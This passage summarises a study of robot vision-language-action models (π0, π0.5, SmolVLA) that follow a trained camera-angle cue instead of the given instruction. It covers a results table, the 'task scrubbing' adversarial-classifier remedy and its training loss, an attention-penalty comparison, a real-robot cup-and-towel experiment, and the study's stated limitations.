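In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues tested what models do when the instruction and the camera angle conflict. They trained several models on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. They counted a trial as following the camera angle if the robot's gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

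| Model | Training | Success, usual angle | Success, swapped angle | Followed the angle when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0 | Task scrubbing | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | Task scrubbing | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | Task scrubbing | 74% | 73% | 0% |

With ordinary training, π0 never completed the instructed task after the swap, but in 99% of trials it went for the bowl that matched the camera angle. This resembles the coherent failures in the CoinRun experiments. SmolVLA also failed in 90% of the swapped trials, but it did not go for the other bowl, so its failures look more like confusion. The two models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine how they failed.

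A stronger vision-language model did not guarantee that a robot would follow instructions better. Gerigk and colleagues put Qwen2.5-VL, which scored highest on general benchmarks among the models they compared, into SmolVLA's design. The resulting robot often followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, and it seldom succeeded.

Task scrubbing, their remedy, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the picture features alone. The training loss is

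L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action is the error in the robot's movements, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the balance. The classifier learns to lower L_task, while the picture-processing part of the model receives the reversed gradient and learns to raise it. The picture features keep shifting to defeat the classifier, so the instruction becomes the steadier guide to the task. The camera angle does not disappear from the features. A new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the task from them.

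The researchers also tried penalising attention to the picture. This worked for SmolVLA, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped trials, even though most of the measured influence on its actions now came from the instruction. Attention weights may therefore be an unreliable measure of what a model uses, including in CounterCount, where correct answers were associated with more attention to the counted parts.

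On a real robot, a variant of SmolVLA learned to move a purple cup to the left when a blue towel lay in the background, and a green cup to the right when there was no towel. When the pairings were swapped, it followed the cue instead of the instruction every time, but task scrubbing completely reversed this. When only the cup's colour differed in training, the robot followed the cue in 17.5% of swapped trials, even without scrubbing.

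The researchers planted all of these cues, and each experiment used only two tasks, so the figures don't show how often robots in use follow a camera angle. They also chose w partly by how well the robots did on swapped pairings, a test that a developer who doesn't know the cue couldn't run. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration. After scrubbing, the π0.5 model from one of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time.
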